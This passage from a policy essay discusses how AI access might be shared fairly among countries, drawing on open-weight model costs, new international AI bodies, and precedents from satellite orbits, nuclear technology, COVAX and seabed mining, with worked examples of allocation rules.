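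The Dialogue gives Barbados a seat and lets it help draft a UN text, but the decisions that affect its access to AI are made elsewhere. The US Commerce Department, for example, can go on issuing export licences as before. The United States is willing to discuss AI with other countries, but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the Security Council in September that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

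A fund could do more for capacity. The UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI recommended one alongside the panel and the Dialogue, but Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that the General Assembly had created only the panel and the Dialogue. The Democratic Republic of Congo endorsed the fund in September. In July, two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, had asked the Dialogue to commit to investing in public compute for the whole world (*Joint statement*, 2026).

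Even a modest fund would help researchers. Mills cites an estimate by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, that fewer than 1,000 AI chips are available to researchers and developers in all of Africa. If an advanced chip costs $30,000, another thousand would cost $30 million, not counting buildings and electricity. By the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for 2026, America's biggest technology companies spend that much on compute in less than half an hour. That sum could double what the continent's laboratories have, though it would not bring any African country near the frontier.

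The signatories of India's declaration, from a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, included the United States, China, Russia, Britain and the European Union. They endorsed making AI resources available to all countries and noted a voluntary Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, object that the text contains no concrete commitments on open-source AI. Both work for organisations that promote open knowledge, so they would naturally want more, but their comparison with recent trade agreements, such as the one between the United States and India, is telling. Those agreements bind governments to stricter protection for intellectual property and trade secrets but contain no real commitment to transfer technology, so sharing AI remains voluntary.

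The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is the newest of these bodies. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry names Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the signatories. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds Brazil, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian founders. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India did not join.

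The organisation is independent of the UN, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its aims include exchanging technology, doing joint research and reducing inequality. The ministry's announcement mentions no budget, no shared compute and no power to bind members, so for now the organisation mainly gives its members a voice, which is new for some governments. Mills notes that in 2024 the UN's advisory body counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. But a body with 29 members, based in one of the two leading AI powers, doesn't meet Mottley's standard that every state should shape the rules.

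Membership hasn't protected anyone's chip supply either. Indonesia and Brazil were founders in July, and the American chip rule of November covered both.

Cai and Guan wrote their report for a forum at the Shanghai conference where China launched the organisation, yet they warn that it is easy to put developing countries on a list of signatories. They think what counts is "not seats at the table but capability provision". They want an international source of finance, and contracts that don't lock countries into one foreign supplier.

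### How close open models come to equal access

Open-weight models have spread AI more than any of these institutions. A student in Dhaka can download the same file as an engineer in Seattle, and no government has to approve the transfer. Chandrasekhar and Ávila cite an estimate that choosing open models over closed ones could have saved users $24.8 billion a year. But access is less equal than the shared download suggests, because open models lag behind the most advanced ones, cost money to run, and work better in some languages than others.

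In his spring 2026 essay *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht put developers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier. This is a rough estimate, not a test result, and the gap may vary by task. If it holds, a country that relies on open models gets each new ability for free within a year of its first appearance. That delay matters little to a nurse who needs a reliable answer about dosage, but it could do serious harm to a bank defending itself against attackers who already have the newest model.

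The gap could also grow. Leicht attributes part of the followers' success to distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires plentiful access to the stronger model, which he expects American developers to restrict to protect their income. A country that has never bought an American model may therefore still depend on American access rules, because they affect how good the free Chinese alternative is.

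Running a large open model takes serious hardware. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the size of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights. If each weight takes up one byte, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so simply holding one copy takes

2,800 / 80 = 35 chips

Compressing each weight to half a byte would cut this to 18 chips but usually lowers quality somewhat. Answering questions takes more memory. Even if all the African chips in Gill's estimate were H100s, together they could hold at most 28 uncompressed copies.

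Suppose a health ministry rents 35 chips at $3 an hour each, or about $920,000 for a full year. If one copy of the model could serve 10,000 occasional users, that would be $92 per user a year, less than half the price of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. Most governments and a large hospital group could afford this, but a rural clinic could not. The clinic could run a smaller model on a single computer and accept weaker answers, or pay a cloud company that runs the large one. The cloud company could cut it off, but any other company with enough chips could offer the same model, so the clinic would be less dependent than if only the model's developer could supply it.

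Renting also brings back some of the dependence that downloading removes, because American companies run most of the data centres that rent out AI chips. Brazil can download Kimi K3 freely, but it now has to ask the US government for permission before importing the chips to run it.

UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of work by the UN's scientific panel, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. Users can also bypass the safety protections more easily in some of these languages.

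Open weights at least let anyone with the skills work on this problem by training the model further on local text. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model, according to an essay published by the Tony Blair Institute. Adapting a model provides some of the capacity that Bangladesh and India want, and costs far less than building one from scratch.

But a model with open weights is not necessarily open source. Chandrasekhar and Ávila explain that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition, also expects developers to publish training scripts and detailed information about their data. Without these, Ukraine's engineers can change a model but can't check everything that went into it or rebuild it. Open weights largely meet the demand for access and prevent a supplier from switching the model off, but they don't give countries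 a say in what the developer makes next.

### Whether a good model is enough

The UN's scientific panel argued in November 2026 that countries don't need frontier models to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises its advice that countries use existing systems, adapt open ones or build their own, depending on the problem they want to solve. The panel thinks the effect of frontier models on whole economies is still uncertain, while narrow systems for health and agriculture have documented benefits. It adds that governments can adapt language models at modest cost using rented compute and carefully chosen local data. Such data can serve many later projects but attract the least investment.

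Leicht thinks that models which are merely good enough will leave countries poorer and less safe, and that suppliers will ration the best ones. He gives three reasons to expect rationing:

1. Developers will restrict dangerous abilities and guard against theft and distillation. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber.
2. Each additional user takes up scarce chips. Last year's abilities get cheaper, but the newest ones have been getting more expensive.
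3. The US government will want to see new models first, and once it controls access it will use that control to win other concessions.

In the future he describes, American security agencies get a new model first, then trusted companies, then customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else gets limited products, and gets full access only when the next model is already going through the same stages.

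The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models soon supported Leicht's third reason, though it kept Fable from foreign customers for a much shorter time than he had feared. Mythos remained harder to get.

The disagreement between Leicht and the panel depends largely on whether a country needs a good model or one as good as its rivals'. Suppose a country's benefit from AI is

q − b(Q − q)

where q is the quality of its own model, Q is the quality of the best model that anyone has, and b measures how much it suffers from being behind. Over a year, the country's model improves from 50 to 60, while the best model improves from 60 to 80.

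| Cost of being behind (b) | Benefit at the start | Benefit a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 |

If b is 0, the country gains from its better model regardless of the frontier's progress. If b is 1, the frontier's progress cancels the gain. If b is 2, the country ends the year worse off than it started, although its own model has improved.

For spotting disease in a cassava field, b is close to zero, because a rival's model doesn't affect the plants. It may be well above 1 for defending a power grid, since attackers look for the network with the weakest protection. Software exports probably fall in between. A government can therefore follow the panel's advice in its agriculture ministry and take Leicht's warning seriously in its cybersecurity agency.

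Leicht extends his argument to companies in every field, but it best fits his main example, cybersecurity. The panel's evidence also has a gap, because nobody has established how much frontier models raise national output. That doesn't mean the effect is small, and while a country waits for proof, its competitors may act sooner.

Leicht doesn't think countries outside the United States and China can solve the problem by building their own frontier models today. He suggests that American allies offer AI companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. A company that broke its promise would lose the electricity and be left with an idle building. If Washington ordered the company to stop serving the host country, it would have a strong reason to lobby against the order. This gives the host the kind of reciprocal power that Pettit recommends, but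 only a country with energy to spare, such as Norway, can offer such a deal. Malawi can hardly meet its own demand for electricity.

### The risks of relying on open weights

For most countries, open models remain the cheapest protection against rationing. Developers can't recall weights they have published, which makes countries' access secure but also prevents developers from withdrawing a model they later find to be dangerous. Users can also train the safeguards out of their copies.

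*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding in stages how openly to release each model. Developers would share capable models more widely once tests showed this was safe, and withhold or restrict them if there was a credible threat of misuse. Applying the same test to every model would still affect countries unequally. If the strongest models failed, American companies could keep using them online, but a country that Washington distrusted would lose its only way to get them.

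Nigeria's complaint about paranoia is partly justified, because withholding one model prevents little harm if another developer publishes an equally capable one. But free release may also be most dangerous for the countries that ask for it. A hospital in Lagos, for example, may have fewer people to defend its network than one in London.

The other risk is that the supply will stop. Most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies. They publish weights because it suits their business, and they can sell the next model as a closed service instead. Beijing could also tell them to stop, just as Washington stopped Anthropic. Alternatives include Google's Gemma and a first open-weight model from Thinking Machines, an American company founded by a former OpenAI executive, but a country that had to use these might get weaker models.

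China could reduce this risk by having its developers promise the members of its new organisation that they will keep publishing weights, or at least give a year's notice before they stop. China's announcement of the founding agreement contains no such promise. If the developers stopped publishing, countries would keep the models they had but fall further behind the frontier each month. A health ministry might run its old model for years without much harm, but a cybersecurity agency would need a new supplier almost immediately.

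## Earlier regimes that mixed the two principles

Governments have written rules for sharing satellite orbits, nuclear technology, Covid-19 vaccines and deep-seabed minerals, all of which only some countries could produce or exploit. Each set of rules gave something to the countries most able or most trusted to use the good, and something to the rest. The provisions for equality did not always last once powerful states wanted more.

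### Satellite orbits

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears stationary from the ground and a fixed dish can receive its signal. Two satellites that use the same frequency from nearly the same position interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, therefore keeps a register of positions and frequencies. Its constitution calls them "limited natural resources" that members must use efficiently, so that countries may have equitable access. In its overview of the rules, ITU describes efficiency and equity as "not always compatible", and it has a separate procedure for each.

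For most frequencies, the first government to file has priority. It submits the details of a planned satellite, negotiates with governments whose satellites might suffer interference, and gains a right that later applicants must respect. The procedure was supposed to assign positions in the orbit as real needs arose, so it roughly allocates by capability, although a government can file without owning a rocket or having a customer.

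In the mid-1980s Tonga began filing for far more orbital positions than it needed so that it could lease them to satellite operators, according to Via Satellite (2004). Others filed to keep their options open. Robert Jones, the director of the ITU's radio bureau, called this behaviour "completely economically rational" in an ITU article. By 2002 the agency was receiving 400 to 500 requests a year, and only about a tenth of the systems would ever be launched, according to ITU's *Paper Tigers* (2002). Engineers had to plan real satellites around the rest, called "paper satellites".

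The ITU introduced fees of roughly 5,000 to 21,000 Swiss francs, a tiny fraction of a satellite's cost. Large satellite-operating countries had generally opposed fees as a burden on their industry, and a handful of developing countries had opposed them as a breach of free access to the orbit. In 2009 the agency began checking which registered satellites existed and removed 145 networks as a result, according to GlobaLex's *"Paper satellites" and the free use of outer space*.

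The problem has since moved to low orbits, where companies operate large fleets of satellites called constellations. In *One million (paper) satellites*, Falle, Wright and colleagues (2023) counted filings for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022, over 115 times the number then operating. Rwanda filed for the largest constellation, of 337,320 satellites, which the press linked to a French company. Falle and colleagues don't accuse Rwanda of bad faith, and note that filing gives such countries a way into a growing industry. Leasing gave Tonga a way in too, because equal standing before the ITU was worth money to a small state even if it never launched a satellite.

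ITU members adopted launch deadlines in 2019, but filings for over 900,000 satellites came afterwards. The deadlines are generous. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) gives them as 10 percent of a constellation within nine years, half within 12 and all of it within 14. China would have to launch 24,400 satellites by its first deadline, but it has at most 1,900 in orbit today. Meanwhile, anyone else who wants the same orbits and frequencies has to queue behind China.

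Under the equal part of the regime, the ITU reserves a share for each country. Foggia and Mendas, in *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, trace this to 1977, when a conference assigned ten television channels to each country outside the Americas. Countries in the Americas got theirs in 1983. A 1988 plan for other communications gave each member a position above the equator and 800 megahertz of bandwidth to serve its own territory. Its stated aim in the treaty text published by the ITU is "to guarantee in practice, for all countries, equitable access".

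Few countries have used their 1988 shares. ITU (2023) lists the shares of only ten members as converted into frequency assignments, the legal step towards operating a satellite: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. A communications satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is hard to justify for a beam that covers only one country, such as Malawi. The plan's technical terms are also dated because they assume dishes 2.7 or 5.5 metres wide, much larger than most customers now use. Members created an extra procedure in 2019 to improve access, but nobody had applied under it by March 2025, according to ITU's *Reports Called by Resolution 218 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). Seven members, including Estonia and Timor-Leste, had no share under the 1988 plan, mainly because they joined the agency later.

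The reserved television shares also deteriorated while unused. Operators could add new systems if the affected governments agreed, and under a rule called implicit agreement, a government that did not reply was treated as agreeing. In 2000, even the worst-served part of Malawi had a margin of protection from interference 3.2 decibels above the standard. By May 2023 the margin was 18.5 decibels below the standard, which means interference had become about 150 times as strong relative to the signal. By then Luxembourg, the home of the satellite company SES, had 14 additional television networks on the ITU's list, and Malawi had none.

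In 2023 ITU members gave 41 countries, including Malawi, new satellite television shares in orbital positions with less interference. They also began requiring operators to get a government's explicit agreement before degrading that country's share beyond a small tolerance.

Equal shares are harder to keep for AI than for orbits. An orbital position that Malawi leaves empty will still be there in fifty years, but an idle chip loses much of its value within a few years. Reserving chips also takes something from the company that made them, whereas nobody made the orbit. Finally, the United States needs other countries to stay off its satellites' frequencies, so it has a selfish reason to respect the register, but it can run a data centre in Texas without Malawi's cooperation.

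The reserved shares cover only the high orbit that mattered in the 1980s, and no country has a reserved share of the low orbits where companies are now building. A guaranteed share of AI could lose its value in the same way if it were tied to a particular kind of chip or model.

### Nuclear technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

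The right to peaceful technology in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty follows the equality rule, since a poor member has the same right as a rich one. The treaty's inspections follow a trust rule. Its cutoff date, which limits nuclear-weapon status to states that exploded a device before 1967, follows neither. The date recognised a head start that nobody could undo. China qualified because it had exploded a bomb in 1964, which did not make it more trustworthy than Sweden.

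A right to nuclear technology doesn't oblige anyone to sell a reactor, and only about thirty countries have nuclear power. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for sales. From 1992 its members would generally sell only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. The inspection condition was a good trust rule in that the exporters published it, it concerned misuse, and any government could meet it by letting the inspectors in.

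India couldn't meet the condition, because it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. On 6 September 2008 the suppliers exempted it anyway, by consensus and on the basis of an American draft (Nuclear Suppliers Group, *NSG Public Statement*, 2008). India's commitments, listed in the group's *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008), included continuing its voluntary halt to nuclear tests and following the group's export rules. Inspectors would see only the civil part of its nuclear programme.

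India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, presented the decision as earned. In *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008), he called it a recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" and of its advanced nuclear technology, thus appealing to both trustworthiness and capability. The claim to trustworthiness had some basis, since India had not spread weapons technology as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had. But South Africa had dismantled its bombs and opened all its facilities to inspection to qualify for the same trade, which India now got while keeping its bombs.

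The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the exemption "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The peace organisation WILPF objected to American pressure on six governments that had opposed it. Commercial interest may also have helped India win the exemption. Srivastava's *NSG Waiver for India* (2008) reports that leaders in Washington, Paris and Moscow were among those who welcomed the decision as historic. All three countries sell reactors. As with the Emirati chip deal, outsiders can't tell how much the decision depended on India's record and how much on its value as a partner and customer.

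The exemption did not make India's access secure either. In 2011 the suppliers barred countries outside the treaty from buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can also produce material for bombs. According to The Hindu, India's foreign minister told Parliament that the country's partners must "fully honour their commitments" from 2008.

The nuclear powers have kept their side of the 1968 bargain only in part. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 in 2025, almost entirely through American and Russian cuts. But none of the five has disarmed, and China's arsenal has been growing. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the treaty's members must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. They still haven't done so, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in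 February 2026. The promise to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully has been kept better. The IAEA supports radiotherapy and crop research in poor countries, though it relies largely on voluntary contributions to fund this work.

The promises made by countries without nuclear weapons were also more specific than those made by the nuclear powers. Countries without weapons had to accept inspections soon after joining, whereas the nuclear powers had no deadline for disarming and no target for warhead numbers. Countries that gave up building frontier AI in return for access to it could end up in the same position as the countries without weapons.

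Inspectors would find AI harder to police than nuclear material. Making fuel for a bomb takes a large plant, and inspectors can weigh the uranium that goes in and comes out. Large clusters of chips are similarly hard to hide, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place. Peaceful and harmful uses are also harder to separate in AI, because a power reactor is not itself a weapon, while the same AI model can help both hospitals and hackers.

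### Vaccines

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), the vaccine alliance Gavi, and CEPI, a fund for vaccine research, set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the world. Rich members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer economies. COVAX planned to allocate doses in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20 percent of its people, which Gavi says would be enough in most countries to protect health workers, older people and others at high risk. After that, the WHO intended to give more doses to countries facing greater danger.

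The philosopher and doctor Ezekiel Emanuel and several colleagues thought this was the wrong kind of equality. Two countries of the same size may have very different epidemics, so equal shares can leave people to die in one while protecting people at little risk in the other. Their Fair Priority Model, published in *Science* in September 2020, would send doses where they prevented the most harm. The first phase aimed to prevent early deaths, measured in years of life lost against the same life expectancy for every country. The second also aimed to reduce economic harm, such as poverty, and the third aimed to end the spread of the disease.

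Suppose two countries of equal population share a million doses, and every thousand doses save one year of life in A and ten in B. Equal shares would save 500 years in A and 5,000 in B. Sending everything to B would save 10,000, so B would get priority under the model until the benefit of a further dose there fell to A's level.

The calculation is the same as under the capability rule, but need affects a country's share more than skill does. Skill still matters, because a country without refrigerators or nurses prevents fewer deaths with each dose. As supplies grew, WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* warned that poorer countries would struggle to store, distribute and administer doses. Shares based on population were also more practical, because anyone could check them without first agreeing on a forecast of the epidemic, and COVAX could promise something to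 every government whose support it needed.

Emanuel and his colleagues also proposed a limit on how far a government could put its own citizens first. It could keep enough vaccine to stop its epidemic from growing, so that each infected person infected fewer than one other on average. Beyond that point, it should release doses that could prevent serious harm elsewhere.

Rich countries kept far more than that by signing their own contracts with manufacturers while the vaccines were still in trials. Canada ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over. COVAX had to compete on the open market for what was left. It had delivered 88 million doses by mid-2021, against a goal of about 337 million by the end of June, according to an expert from Médecins Sans Frontières quoted by Health Policy Watch. By September, 80 percent of people in wealthy countries had received a first dose,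 compared with a fifth in low- and middle-income countries, Medical Xpress (2021) reported.

COVAX had distributed about one billion doses by December 2021, roughly half of its plan. An evaluation published by Gavi attributes the shortfall to rich countries' early and aggressive buying, India's halt to vaccine exports and possibly the low priority that some manufacturers gave COVAX. It is hard to say how much each contributed. India's government stopped exports during a severe wave of infections at home, which is different from a rich country hoarding doses. But COVAX had relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, so a single government's decision could cut off much of its supply.

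COVAX's result for the poorest countries was better than its overall result. 3ie reports that 833 million of the doses went to the poorer economies in the scheme, close to the target of 950 million, and that COVAX provided 79 percent of low-income countries' supply that year. But most of these doses came late. COVAX had distributed only 243 million doses to poorer countries by early September, and people had died while waiting for vaccines.

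Vaccines were easier to share than AI in two respects. A person needs only a few doses, so rich countries eventually had more than they could use and gave some away. By 2022 supply had caught up with demand. AI companies still want more chips no matter how many they have, so a poor country that waits for a surplus may wait indefinitely. Infections abroad could also produce new variants, which gave rich countries a selfish reason to vaccinate foreigners. They have less selfish reason to pay for chatbot access in a country such as Malawi.

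### The deep seabed

Lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the ocean floor. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, declares the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. A company that wants to mine there needs a government to sponsor it and a contract from the International Seabed Authority.

The convention's two-site rule rewards ability but also reserves a share. An applicant must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The Authority then reserves one part for developing countries or for the Enterprise, an international mining body that the convention provides for, and the applicant gets the other. A company with the money and skill to find minerals therefore gets half of what it finds. The reserved half gives priority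 to poorer countries rather than an equal share to every state.

The rule works like one child cutting a cake and another choosing a piece. Suppose the whole area is worth 100, and the applicant divides it into sites worth v and 100 − v. If the Authority takes the better one, the applicant receives

min(v, 100 − v)

which is largest when v is 50. A company that offers sites worth 70 and 30 ends up with 30, so it does best to make them equal.

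This argument assumes that the Authority can tell which site is better, although the applicant has surveyed both and knows more. If the Authority can't tell and tosses a coin, an applicant that splits the area 70–30 has an even chance of keeping 70 or 30, so on average it gets 50 and gains nothing from the uneven split. But if the applicant can make the poor site look like the rich one, the Authority will take the site worth 30 and leave it with 70. That is why the applicant has to hand over its data, and why the Authority needs geologists who can spot a false survey. Their task is still easier than valuing a mine, because they only have to compare two sites.

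In 1982 US President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention, mainly because of its mining rules, and most large industrial countries stayed out. To bring them in, governments negotiated a second agreement in 1994, which removed much of the support that would have helped poorer countries use their reserved sites. Mining companies no longer had to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and member states no longer had to finance its first mine. The agreement also dropped the production limits that would have protected countries mining the same metals on land, and it let groups of major consumers and investors block decisions in the Authority's council.

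The two-site rule survived in a weaker form. The Enterprise must begin its operations through joint ventures with other companies. If the Enterprise doesn't apply to use a reserved site within 15 years, the company that gave up the site may apply for it, as long as that company offers the Enterprise a partnership. For some minerals, later regulations let an applicant offer a stake in a joint venture instead of a second site. The United States has not joined the convention.

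Some developing countries have taken up reserved sites. Annex III of the United Nations convention restricts who may apply for them, so a foreign company needs a developing country as its sponsor. Nauru and Tonga sponsored exploration by subsidiaries of what is now The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The company supplies the ships and relies on the two states for the legal right to explore, much as satellite operators once relied on Tonga for orbital positions.

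Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially by mid-2025, and the Authority was still negotiating the rules for mining it. In April of that year President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, and The Metals Company applied for one within days. If companies can get an American licence without giving up a second site, the rule requiring them to give one up may fail just as the minerals become worth mining.

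Applying the rule to AI would be harder, because a developer has to build a data centre before anyone can divide it. Taking half of something a company paid to build discourages investment more than taking half of something it found. Each half of a divided data centre may also be too small to train a frontier model.

### Which equal shares lasted

| Equal or reserved share | When states agreed on it | What became of it |
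|---|---|---|
| Orbital positions | 1977–88, in frequency bands that few satellites used | Still reserved; later systems degraded many, and states repaired some in 2023 |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | 1968, when companies were already selling reactors | The right remains; suppliers attach conditions and exempted India |
| Vaccines for 20 percent of people | 2020, before regulators had approved the main vaccines | Arrived late, with half the planned total by the end of 2021 |
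| Seabed sites | 1982, before anyone could mine at a profit | Still reserved; states removed the funding and technology in 1994 |

The shares in orbits and seabed sites have lasted best, and states agreed on both before anyone had a profitable business in the part set aside. COVAX also acted early, but it failed to protect its shares because it had only a plan for dividing whatever it managed to buy, while rich countries had contracts for the doses themselves. These cases suggest that an early agreement helps if it gives countries a claim to the good itself. In AI, the closest equivalent to an unused orbit is a data centre that has not yet been built.

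Strong states may also have respected these shares mainly because they gave up so little by doing so. An unused position above the equator and a patch of ocean floor that nobody could mine were easy to leave alone. Four cases can't show whether this mattered more than timing, because the shares that states reserved successfully were both set aside early and easy to give up. If states respected the shares because they gave up little, the record is a poor guide to AI, where reserving even a small part of the supply means refusing customers who are ready to pay.

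The strong states resisted hardest when a share was about to become usable. They removed the funding for the Enterprise's mine but let it keep its sites, and they withheld enrichment technology while recognising the right to peaceful nuclear energy. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) concludes from health and space that sharing benefits has rarely reduced imbalances of power. These four regimes mostly support that conclusion. COVAX is a partial exception in that it supplied most of the poorest countries' vaccines in 2021, but it gave those countries no more power over the manufacturers.

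The ITU's 2023 repair is the one clear case in which countries recovered much of what they had lost. They had votes in the body that made the rules. Engineers had also recorded each country's protection from interference in decibels, so Malawi could prove how far its share had deteriorated. The nuclear treaty promises only the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology, and a country that receives very little has no agreed figure to show that anyone broke the promise.

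## Ways of combining merit and equality, and whether they would hold

Diplomats arrived at the rules for orbits, nuclear technology and the seabed, which mix merit and equality, by bargaining. Rules for AI could combine the two principles deliberately. They could average them, or guarantee every country a minimum and allocate the rest by merit. They could also apply different principles to using, hosting and building AI, or offer access in exchange for safety commitments.

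### Averages and floors

In the four-country example, A has 5 percent of the people and half the skilled users, while C has 64.5 percent of the people and 19 percent of the skilled users. Suppose the allocator divides 400 of the 1,000 units by population and 600 by number of skilled users. A gets 20 units for its population and 300 for its skilled users. The totals are 320 for A, 300 for B, 372 for C and 8 for D. C gets almost twice as much as under the capability rule, but far less than the 645 it would get under equal shares per person.

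Two rules produce these numbers, but they give different results when the supply changes. Under a weighted average, the allocator always divides 40 percent of the supply by population. Under a floor, the allocator first gives every country 2 units per million people, the amount assumed earlier for basic health and school services, and then divides the rest by skill.

| Supply and rule | A | B | C | D |
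|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units, either rule | 320 | 300 | 372 | 8 |
| 500 units, weighted average | 160 | 150 | 186 | 4 |
| 500 units, floor | 70 | 150 | 277 | 3 |
| 2,000 units, weighted average | 640 | 600 | 744 | 16 |
| 2,000 units, floor | 820 | 600 | 562 | 18 |

In a shortage, the weighted average leaves C with 1.4 units per million people, too few for its clinics and schools. The floor protects them by giving A less. When compute is plentiful, the floor lets A take a larger share, because every country already has enough for basic services.

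A weighted average is only a compromise between merit and equality. Nothing in the argument for either one justifies a weight of 40 percent rather than 30, so the number will favor whoever bargains harder. There is a reason for the size of a floor, and a floor also fully satisfies some people on both sides. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt that everyone should have enough has no complaint about inequality above the floor, and a supporter of the capability rule may accept the floor if the first few units do a lot of good everywhere. But the floor is still a compromise for someone who believes that Malawians have a right to the same share as Americans, because it gives Malawians less than she thinks they are owed.

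### Different rules for use, hosting and building

The arguments for equality, trust and capability depend on different facts, which hold at different levels of access. Answering a nurse's occasional questions costs little, and a supplier can close her account if she misuses it, so an equality rule suits light use. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, so a trust rule suits decisions about who may host secret weights. Training clusters are scarce and only skilled teams can do much with them, so a capability rule suits decisions about who builds models.

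This approach comes closer to reconciling the principles than an average does, because it uses each rule where the argument for it is strong. If C and D fail the trust test, the allocator could put all the chips in A and B. It could then reserve 400 units for answering questions from people in all four countries, shared out by the equality rule, and give the other 600 to the best projects. Residents of C would get 258 units' worth of answers, even though C would have no chips.

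However, the people of C would depend on two foreign governments that could cut them off, so they would need a rule that allows withdrawal only for cause. The arrangement also does little to address the claim by India's foreign minister of a right to develop models as well as use them. Finally, the levels overlap, because a country whose ministries run thousands of AI agents all day is only using AI but needs many scarce chips to do so.

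### Access in exchange for commitments

Under an exchange, a country gets access if it accepts safety commitments, such as letting inspectors in or not training dangerous models. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes one such proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities. Members would share benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a harsher version modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, states that stayed out would lose access to the most advanced chips.

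Suppose a country loses 30 by accepting the commitments and gains 50 from the access. The supplier loses 20 by providing the access and gains security worth 25 from the commitments. The country's net gain is 20 and the supplier's is 5, so both have a reason to sign even if they disagree about justice.

An exchange therefore reconciles interests more than principles. It can satisfy a trust rule, since every recipient has accepted checks. It satisfies equality only in the weak sense that every country gets the same offer, and some countries have little to trade. Malawi is not close to training a dangerous model, so its promise not to train one is worth almost nothing to Washington. The countries with the most to trade are those that could otherwise pose a threat.

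### How slowly a floor narrows the gap

The division also affects who will be skilled later. Suppose each country gains skilled users in proportion to the compute it receives. Under the capability rule, compute is proportional to the number of skilled users, so that number grows by the same percentage in every country, and A keeps its half of the total indefinitely.

Under the mixed rule, a country with a share p of the people and a share s of the skilled users receives this share of the compute:

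0.4p + 0.6s

If s is larger than p, as in A, the country gets less than its share of skill would give it, so s falls towards p. If s is smaller, as in C, it rises. Suppose also that each year's access adds a tenth of the starting stock of skilled users. After t years, the total stock is 1 + t/10 times what it was, and the gap between s and p has shrunk to roughly this fraction of its original size:

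(1 + t/10)^(−0.4)

The gap halves when 1 + t/10 reaches 2^(1/0.4), or about 5.7, which takes 47 years. Working it out year by year gives 48.

| | Share of people | Share of skilled users now | After 10 years | After 48 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% | 27.5% |
| B | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| C | 64.5% | 19.0% | 29.8% | 41.8% |
| D | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

After 48 years, a resident of A is still more than eight times as likely as a resident of C to be a skilled user, down from 34 times at the start. The gap closes slowly partly because 60 percent of the compute keeps reinforcing the old pattern. Halving the gap would take ten years if the allocator divided all the compute by population, but more than 300 if it divided only 20 percent that way.

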